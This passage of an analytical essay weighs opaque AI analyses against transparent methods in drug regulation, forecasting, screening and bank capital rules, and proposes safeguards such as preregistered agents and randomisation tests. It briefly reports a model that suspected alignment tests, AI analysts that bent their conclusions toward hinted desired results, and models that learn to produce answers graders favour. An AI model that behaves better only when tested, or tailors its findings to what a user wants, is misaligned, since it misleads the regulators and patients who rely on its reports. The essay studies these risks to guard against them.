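The model may also be able to tell when someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release Anthropic model usually considered that it might be in an alignment test. This does not show that the model acted differently as a result. But if an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its reliability in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. DeepMind's hurricane model cannot detect a test in this way,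 because it receives the same kind of weather data whether or not anyone is scoring it.

Shared errors are a further reason for caution. If every run has errors of the same size and any two runs have the same correlation between their errors, averaging them is worth only:

equivalent number of independent analyses = number of runs / (1 + (number of runs − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between runs is 0.5, 20 runs provide as much information as 1.9 independent analyses, and no number of runs provides more than two would. Errors can also be correlated across decisions. If most companies and regulators use one model, a recurring error in how it handles missing patients could bias dozens of drug approvals in the same direction. Separate human teams also make mistakes, but theirs are less likely to all go in the same direction.

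*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that more capable models can be riskier. Allen and Peterson tested 14 language models on simulated data about hospital mergers and prices, so they knew the correct answer. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions often changed their conclusions the most when the instructions hinted at a desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that sees more valid analyses and reads a user's wishes more accurately has more ways to go wrong.

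This relationship does not always hold. Codex barely changed its conclusions when asked for support. In Bertran's experiment, the auditor rejected 5% of Sonnet 4.5's neutral runs, the lowest rate of the four models, and 41% of its runs when it had to search for support. Qwen3 Coder had one of the two highest neutral rates, at 29%, and its rate rose to 82% when it had to search for support. By the auditor's standard, Sonnet 4.5 did better than Qwen3 Coder both in neutral runs and under pressure. Developers can train models to resist such pressure, so the link may weaken or reverse.

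### The case against a growing preference for legibility

The cost of ignoring an opaque method grows as the method improves. Suppose two methods answer a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is:

a × (1 − s) / [a × (1 − s) + s × (1 − a)]

Here a is the AI's accuracy and s is the standard method's accuracy, assumed to be 80% in the table.

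| AI's accuracy | Chance the AI is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

Always following the standard method produces ten more wrong answers per 100 decisions than following the AI when the AI is 90% accurate, and 19 more when it is 99% accurate. In medicine, those errors could mean that patients never receive effective drugs. If the preference for the standard method grew with the AI's capability, it would be strongest when it did the most harm.

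Some sound judgment is also hard to break into steps. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, searched through possible moves, and a person could read each line of play. But it evaluated the resulting positions with a neural network trained on a huge number of games. If AlphaGo had played only moves that could be justified with a few readable lines, it would have played worse. Human experts similarly struggle to explain judgments that rest on years of practice.

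In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter notes that people trust chess engines whose moves make no sense to them, because the engines clearly play better. Carter expects AI scientists to improve when people stop directing them, and accepts that breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility. But the chess comparison supports opaque judgment mainly in fields with good feedback. A chess game shows within hours who played better, whereas a drug trial never reveals the drug's true effect.

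Demanding reasons can also backfire, because a regulator who rewards readable explanations might simply get more persuasive ones. A person may reach a conclusion by intuition and then construct an argument for it, in which case refuting the argument won't change the conclusion. An AI agent can do the same. Miao's agents gave good statistical reasons for adding controls or leaving them out, but which reasons they gave depended partly on the belief included in their instructions.

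Finally, better AI can improve transparent methods. The FDA's simple rule for anakinra came partly from a neural network. Agents can also check other people's work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. Alizadeh's agents found a misprint in a published table, where a result had two significance stars instead of one.

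A simple program sometimes checks an analysis better than an AI model does. In fewer than 1% of Bertran's runs, the analyst confused the direction of the hypothesis and reported support when the estimate pointed the other way. The AI auditor did not reliably catch this error. The researchers corrected these cases with a rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the sign the hypothesis predicted.

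Researchers can use agents to measure how unusual a published analysis is. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 AI analyses of the immigration data that had passed review, at a cost of about $100. They then gave each human result an m-value, which is twice the share of AI analyses whose results were at least as extreme in the same direction. An m-value below 0.05 puts a result in the most extreme 2.5% on either side. Of the human results, 13.5% were this extreme, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of the AI collection.

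Miao and colleagues read this excess as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that human researchers know methods the agents rarely use, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods absent from the AI collection. Because an unusual analysis may be the best one, the m-value is more useful as a reason to ask why an analyst made a rare choice than as a verdict on the analysis. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a blog post, raises the same difficulty about any report of many analyses: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?"

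### A fixed default or a heavier burden of proof

A fixed default would favor the transparent method in every conflict, however strong the evidence for the opaque one. The arguments from capability do not justify such a strong rule, because they concern ways a track record can mislead, and researchers can measure most of these.

An agent might be right in 95% of tests, compared with 80% for the standard method. If it does as well in real use, it is right in 83% of the cases where the two disagree. If its accuracy falls to 75% in real use, because it behaves differently outside tests or has learned to produce answers that graders favour, it is right in only 43% of those cases. Whether the agent should override the standard method therefore depends on its accuracy in real use, which a regulator can estimate by scoring a random sample of real cases once the truth is known. A heavier burden of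 proof would require this evidence before an override, while a fixed default would apply regardless of it.

The argument about reviewers also depends on how quickly detection falls relative to the error rate. In the earlier example, undetected errors rose from two to three in 100 analyses because detection fell faster. If the better agent made errors in only 2% of analyses, reviewers who caught 40% of them would miss 1.2 in every 100 analyses, and the approved results would be more reliable than before. The burden should therefore grow when AI improves faster than the people and tools that check it. Progress in AI alone does not justify a greater burden, because checking may improve as quickly, as it has for mathematical proofs.

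A default in favour of transparent methods would also miss much of the problem. Most of the AI analysts in these experiments used standard statistics and wrote readable reports. The danger came from their freedom to choose which of many readable analyses to report. To guard against this, a regulator needs a record of how the agent chose its analysis, or a plan that leaves the agent little discretion.

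If the true answer never becomes known, placing a burden of proof on the AI is nearly the same as defaulting to the planned analysis. A regulator cannot check an AI's estimate of a drug's effect in a single trial against the true effect, and the AI's record on other tasks may not carry over. A sponsor could offer later trials that confirmed the agent's earlier conclusions, but these take years and may involve other drugs and diseases. Until such evidence exists, an AI analyst that contradicts the planned analysis would almost always fail to meet the burden. The sponsor's better option is to include the agent in the analysis plan.

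### What a plan for an AI analyst would contain

Freezing the model is not enough, because a frozen agent can still give a different answer each time. A plan for a drug trial would have to settle at least the following before anyone unblinds the data:

- **The question.** People write down the estimand, including how to treat patients who stop the drug or take another one.
- **The agent.** The plan names the exact version of the model and includes its full instructions, its settings and the tools it may use. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish these instructions along with code and data.
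- **The data rules.** The plan covers exclusions, missing values, special codes, outliers and permitted covariates. A blinded statistician settles anything it failed to foresee.
- **The runs.** The plan fixes how many times the agent will run and how to combine the results, for example by taking the median estimate. The sponsor keeps every run, including failures.
- **The verdict.** People write the decision rule, and a short program applies it to the estimate. The agent's own written conclusion has no effect on whether the trial succeeds.
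- **Conflicts.** The plan states what happens if the agent and a conventional analysis disagree.

The safest arrangement is for the agent to develop its analysis on blinded data and hand over finished code. Statisticians can then read the code, lock it and run it once on the data with the real treatment groups. The agent has no more choices to make by then, and the analysis is as easy to inspect as one a person wrote.

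If the agent has to work on the unblinded data, the sponsor can still control false positives with a randomisation test. A computer makes many copies of the data and reassigns the treatment labels in each by the same random procedure the trial used. The agent analyses the real data and every copy under identical instructions. Then:

p-value = (1 + number of copies with a result at least as favourable) / (1 + number of copies)

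If two of 99 copies look at least as good for the drug as the real data, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. If the drug has no effect on any patient's outcome, the real assignment is one more random assignment, so the test is valid however the agent works. An agent that tends to find benefits will find them in the copies too, as Miao's agents found differences in shuffled data, which will raise the p-value. At $1.68 a run, 100 runs would cost $168.

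The test is invalid if the agent can recognise the real data. Side effects could reveal the treatment groups, so the agent should see only the outcome and facts recorded before treatment, and should have no access to earlier reports of the trial. A small p-value would be evidence that the drug had an effect, but not that the agent had measured the size of the benefit correctly.

A sponsor that had already seen the data could still try several models and name the most favourable one in the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes in its title that researchers commit to a model that does not exist yet, so nobody could have tried it on the data. The drawback for a drug trial is that an untried model has no track record. Blinding solves the same problem without that drawback, provided that the sponsor names the model before anyone can see which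 patients received the drug.

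## What the cases share and where they differ

Analysts can use an analysis plan to specify in advance which result counts if an AI analysis and a conventional one disagree, but they still need a reason to prefer one. The eight cases suggest several possible reasons.

| Case | When people learn the truth | Opaque method fixed in advance? | Who ran it, and their interest | Can people check the result? | Cost of a wrong answer | What happened when methods disagreed |
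|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' rules (anakinra) | Soon for suPAR, never for the drug's effect on one patient | No, but the FDA fixed the resulting rule before later tests | FDA staff, with no sales at stake | Yes, against blood tests | The wrong patients get or miss the drug | The two methods agreed |
| Liver biopsies | Years later, from patients' health | Not in the re-read trials | PathAI and drug companies, which gain from approvals | Partly | A useless drug approved, or a good one dropped | Old results stood; in new trials the AI score prevails over one-point objections |
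| Trial statistics | Never directly | Yes | Sponsors, who want a positive trial | The method, but not the drug's effect | A trial too small to detect a real effect | The plan allowed only one main result |
| Drug impurities | After a laboratory test | Yes | Manufacturers, who save money by clearing an impurity | Yes, usually | Exposure to a carcinogen, or an unneeded test | The warning held unless a test or expert review overturned it |
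| Hurricanes | Within days | Yes | Public forecasters, with no financial stake in the track | Only afterwards | Deaths, or a needless evacuation | Forecasters moved part of the way to the AI |
| Breast screening | Weeks to two years | Yes | Screening programmes using a company's software | Often, with more scans or a biopsy | A missed cancer, or a needless recall | Radiologists decided, and cleared most women whom only the AI had flagged |
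| Mathematical proofs | When a checker accepts the proof | Not needed | AI companies, which gain prestige | Yes, step by step | Later work built on a false theorem | The proof prevailed over expert opinion |
| AI agents | Usually never | Only if a plan fixes the model, instructions and runs | Researchers so far; a sponsor would want a favourable answer | The code, but not the choice of analysis | A false conclusion that looks sound | Only experiments so far |

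The hurricane model and the proof-writing models changed expert opinion the most. Nobody could follow how these models reached their answers, but people could soon check whether the answers were right. Biopsy software is an exception, because regulators let its score stand when a pathologist disagrees by one point, even though patients' outcomes take years to appear. In that case, the usual way of scoring biopsies was itself unreliable.

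Slow feedback and a financial interest often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them justifies more caution. Drug companies have both, while hurricane forecasters have neither. The impurities case helps to separate them, because manufacturers have a financial interest in the answer but a laboratory test can settle it. Regulators accept manufacturers' own predictions in this case, which suggests that a financial interest matters less when outsiders can easily check the result.

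### How often the better method loses a disagreement

Suppose an opaque method is right 95% of the time, a transparent one is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expected results are:

| | Transparent method right | Transparent method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque method right | 855 | 95 |
| Opaque method wrong | 45 | 5 |

The methods disagree in 140 cases, and the opaque one is right in 95 of them (68%). So even a method with half the error rate of the other is wrong in almost a third of their disagreements. If distribution shift cuts the opaque method's accuracy to 85% and leaves the transparent method's at 90%, the opaque method is right in 85 disagreements (39%) and wrong in 135. People should then follow the transparent method when the two disagree.

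The 68% is an average over two kinds of disagreement, and the opaque method's accuracy can differ greatly between them if one answer is rare. Suppose the true answer is "yes" in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, and each method is equally accurate on both answers. In 50 cases, the opaque method's answer will be "yes" and the transparent method's "no", and the opaque method will be right in only 19% of them. In 90 cases, the answers will be reversed, and the opaque method will be right in 95% of them. In screening, most warnings from a single reader are false alarms, even if that reader is very good, because very few of the women have cancer.

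### Shared errors and unequal costs

When the two methods' errors are not independent, the general formula is:

opaque method's share of disagreements won = (t − b) / (t + o − 2b)

The transparent method's error rate is t, the opaque method's error rate is o, and the share of cases in which both are wrong is b. In the first example, b is 0.5% if the errors are independent. If b is 4% instead, the methods disagree in only 70 cases per 1,000, and the opaque one is right in 60 of them, or 86%. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the more accurate method in a disagreement, but they also make agreement less reassuring. When the two methods agree, they are wrong 0.6% of the time if their errors are independent, and 4.3% of the time if b is 4%.

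The more probable answer isn't always the one to act on, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. People should act as if the answer is "yes" when its probability exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) derives an equivalent threshold for choosing between watching a patient and treating the patient aggressively. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. In the example where "yes" is rare, a lone "yes" from the opaque method has a 19% chance of being right, so people should act on it even though it is probably wrong. They should not act on a lone "yes" from the transparent method, which has only a 5% chance of being right.

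### Why past disagreements are the better record

If two methods answer the same questions, the one with more right answers overall must also be right more often when they disagree, because they score equally wherever they agree. But developers often test methods on different questions, and overall scores don't show which kinds of disagreement each method tends to get right.

In the drug companies' data on impurities, for example, the statistical model was right in 47% of its disagreements with the expert rules, which suggests that the two were about equally reliable in those cases. But the model was right in 62.5% of the disagreements in which it called a chemical safe, and in only 24.7% of those in which it called one unsafe. A reviewer who knew only the 47% figure would have trusted the model too little when it called a chemical safe and too much when it called one unsafe.

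Disagreements also tend to involve harder or more unusual cases, whereas easy cases can make up most of an overall score. Scoring only the disagreements takes less work, since in the first example researchers would need the true answer in 140 cases instead of 1,000. The main difficulty is sample size, because a model that guessed at random would win at least 14 of 20 disagreements about 6% of the time. The record also has to include cases in which nobody acted on the warning, such as the women whom radiologists cleared after an AI flag, because some of them may have had cancer.

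### When a person should set aside a formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of trouble on parole. The experts never did better than the formulas. But Meehl also described when anyone should abandon a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The professor will almost certainly stay home, but broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

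In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" for social questions: given the same evidence, a formula is at least as reliable as an expert, and typically more so. The rule does not apply to someone who knows about the broken leg, because that person has more evidence than the formula uses.

Extra evidence helps less than experts tend to expect. In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed studies, including some in which experts had additional information, such as interviews, and still found no advantage for them over formulas. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

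A 2023 paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured overrides directly, by studying American judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. So judges do sometimes know something that justifies an override, but most of them overruled the algorithm in cases where they did not.

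On a yes-or-no question, overrides improve accuracy only if they are right more than half the time. Suppose a formula is right in 90% of cases. If an expert overrules it in 20% of cases and is right in 40% of those, accuracy falls to 86%. If an expert overrules it in 2% of cases and is right in 95% of those, accuracy rises to 91.8%.

### When a formula should give way to an opaque model

In Meehl's comparisons, the formula was transparent and the expert's intuition was opaque. An AI model that contradicts a formula is in the expert's position, except that its output may not identify the exceptional fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, that would justify overriding the formula.

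Whether to trust the model over the formula depends partly on whether the model has evidence that the formula lacks. If both use the same short table of patient data, the model can only be combining the same facts differently, and the main reason to believe it is its record in past disagreements. If the model also uses a scan or years of medical notes, it may have found a "broken leg", an important fact the formula leaves out, and people can look for it. The Swedish researchers did this by offering an MRI to women with high AI scores, and the scans showed tumours that doctors could then confirm. Analysts can also run the model again without the extra evidence. If its answer then matches the formula's, they know which evidence to examine.

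When nobody can find the decisive fact, it may still be reasonable to follow the model, but only if it has a good record in similar disputes. People should also write the rule for overrides in advance. Researchers can test a rule such as "follow the model if its stated confidence is above 95%" on thousands of old cases before anyone relies on it. The judges chose case by case, so nobody could measure how well they did until they had made many decisions.

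### A limit on how far banks' models can go

Bank regulators allow a partial override. A bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The minimum is 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the standardised approach, regulators publish the weights and anyone can repeat the calculation. With a supervisor's approval, a bank can use its own models instead. The bank benefits from a lower estimate of risk, because it can then hold less capital, which usually increases the return to shareholders.

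The output floor limits the reduction. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, the international standard, a bank must use:

risk-weighted assets = the higher of (total from the bank's approved methods) and (72.5% × standardised total)

In the committee's example, the bank's own total is 76 and the standardised total is 140. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank has to use 101.5. Its models reduce the requirement by 27.5%, instead of the 46% reduction it would get without the floor. The floor never lowers the requirement, so if the bank's own methods gave 150, it would have to use 150.

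The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says it aims to reduce excessive differences between banks' calculations and make their capital ratios easier to compare. Its *Transitional arrangements* raises the floor from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. The European Union started in 2025. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reported that the full rules would raise European banks' risk charges by an average of 8% by 2033.

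A floor makes sense when a model's record covers ordinary conditions but the decision is about extraordinary ones. Banks learn within a year or so which borrowers have defaulted, but they hold capital for severe crises, which are rare. A model could predict defaults well for a decade and still badly underestimate the losses in a crisis.

The floor also has a drawback, which is that it applies equally to good and bad models. In the committee's example, the bank has to use 101.5 whether its own total is 76 or 100, so it gains nothing from a better model or safer loans. It may even do better by replacing safe loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight.

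European supervisors disagree about whether the floor is still needed at its planned level. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands were resisting the French push for capital relief. In December, a deputy at the French regulator argued that reviews and repairs of banks' models had already dealt with the excessive variation (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). American regulators proposed in March to rely less on such models. Their proposal would end the approaches that let the largest banks use internal models (Orrick InfoBytes, 2026), although banks could keep a revised models-based approach for market risk, alongside a new standardised method (Federal Reserve, 2026).

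### What European supervisors ask of machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. Internal models produced about 60% of those banks' risk-weighted credit exposure in June 2024, according to an ECB (2025) press release that also announced new conditions for machine learning. These conditions apply in addition to the floor, which limits the damage from a bad model but doesn't improve the model.

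In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2025) tells banks to avoid needless complexity and to weigh any gain in performance against the complexity it requires. European law already requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". If a bank can't see why its model's inputs lead to its outputs, the ECB expects it to use explanation tools that show how much each input contributes, overall and to each prediction. The bank's validators must check those tools at least once a year, and must test the model on borrowers and periods that its developers did not use.

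The ECB lets banks use models that keep changing after approval, which the European Medicines Agency bans in late-stage drug trials. A bank must justify using such a model, prevent it from making major changes automatically, and watch for small changes that add up to a major one. These conditions remained after a June 2026 update, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

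The ECB's rules on human overrides address Meehl's broken-leg problem. When staff overrule a machine-learning model that uses many inputs, they should record what information the model lacked and why it mattered. The bank should also measure, where it can, whether overrides improve the ratings. The ECB treats very frequent overrides as a strong sign that something may be wrong with the model's design. The bail study suggests that the staff may be at fault instead, so the bank needs the measured results to tell which it is.

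Partial override is easiest when the decision is a matter of degree, such as an amount of capital or the position of a forecast track. Drug approval is closer to a yes-or-no decision, but regulators can also approve a drug for a narrower group of patients or ask for another trial.

### The objection that decisions should minimise harm

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, objects to any use of hypothesis tests to choose treatments. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of adopting a treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10% to 20% risk of missing one that is better. Manski finds no justification for that difference. The convention also ignores how much patients lose from each mistake.

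Manski would judge a decision rule by its regret:

regret = probability of choosing the worse treatment × loss of patient welfare from that choice

Since nobody knows in advance which treatment is better, or by how much, Manski recommends a rule that keeps the largest possible regret small. In common settings, choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial comes close to doing so. This result measures patients' overall welfare. With a blood thinner, for example, analysts would combine the strokes it prevents with the serious bleeding it causes, instead of making stroke the primary outcome and bleeding a secondary one.

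The difference can be large. The melanoma trial MSLT-II enrolled 1,939 patients to compare lymph node surgery with observation. Its planners accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough for that level of regret, even after counting the harm from a common side effect of the surgery.

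On this view, if an AI analysis gives the best estimate of what will help patients, a regulator should act on it regardless of the plan. Some apparent conflicts would also disappear. Both readings favoured the drug in the liver trial FALCON 1, so a regulator who compared the sizes of the two effects instead of their significance might have seen little disagreement between them.

Manski is right that the 5% threshold has no special authority, but minimising regret still requires a rule fixed in advance. A rule's regret depends on how it would perform over many repetitions of the trial, and trying ten analyses and using the most favourable one performs very badly. If a drug is slightly worse than the usual treatment, a single analysis will favour it a little less than half the time, but at least one of ten independent analyses will favour it about 99.9% of the time.

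The theory also assumes a decision-maker who wants the best for patients, but the evidence on a new drug usually comes from a company that wants to sell it. Tetenov analysed this problem in a 2016 paper. Suppose a trial costs $15 million and approval is worth $100 million to the company. Testing a drug the company knows is useless then loses money on average if the chance of approval is below 15%, which is about the break-even chance Tetenov estimated for an average late-stage trial. A single planned test gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of approval, so the company would lose $12.5 million on average. If it could pick the best of ten independent analyses, the chance would be about 22%, and it would gain about $7 million on average. Strict testing therefore discourages companies from running trials of drugs they know are useless, although Tetenov's estimate suggests a looser threshold could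 do so too.

An opaque model adds the problem of bias, which a larger trial does not reduce. Manski has emphasised this problem in other work. If nobody knows how far off a model's estimate could be in the present case, the possible regret from relying on it is large, however precise it looks. Evidence from past disagreements would narrow the range of possible error, so minimising regret also calls for a relevant record.

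Manski's example of excessive caution shows how waiting for more evidence can help. In an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19, 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 on standard care. The researchers reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski argues that doctors could reasonably have seen the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs, especially since no standard treatment was known to work well. Later in 2020, the British RECOVERY trial tested the same drugs against usual care in about 5,000 patients, and 23% of the treated patients died, compared with 22% of the others. Using the drugs earlier may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. But if doctors had adopted them for everyone, it would have been harder to run the trial that showed they did not help.

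Regulators can still use much of Manski's argument if they weigh the harms before the trial begins. For a fatal disease with no treatment, they could agree to a looser threshold than 5%. They could also make an AI analysis the primary one if its record is good enough.
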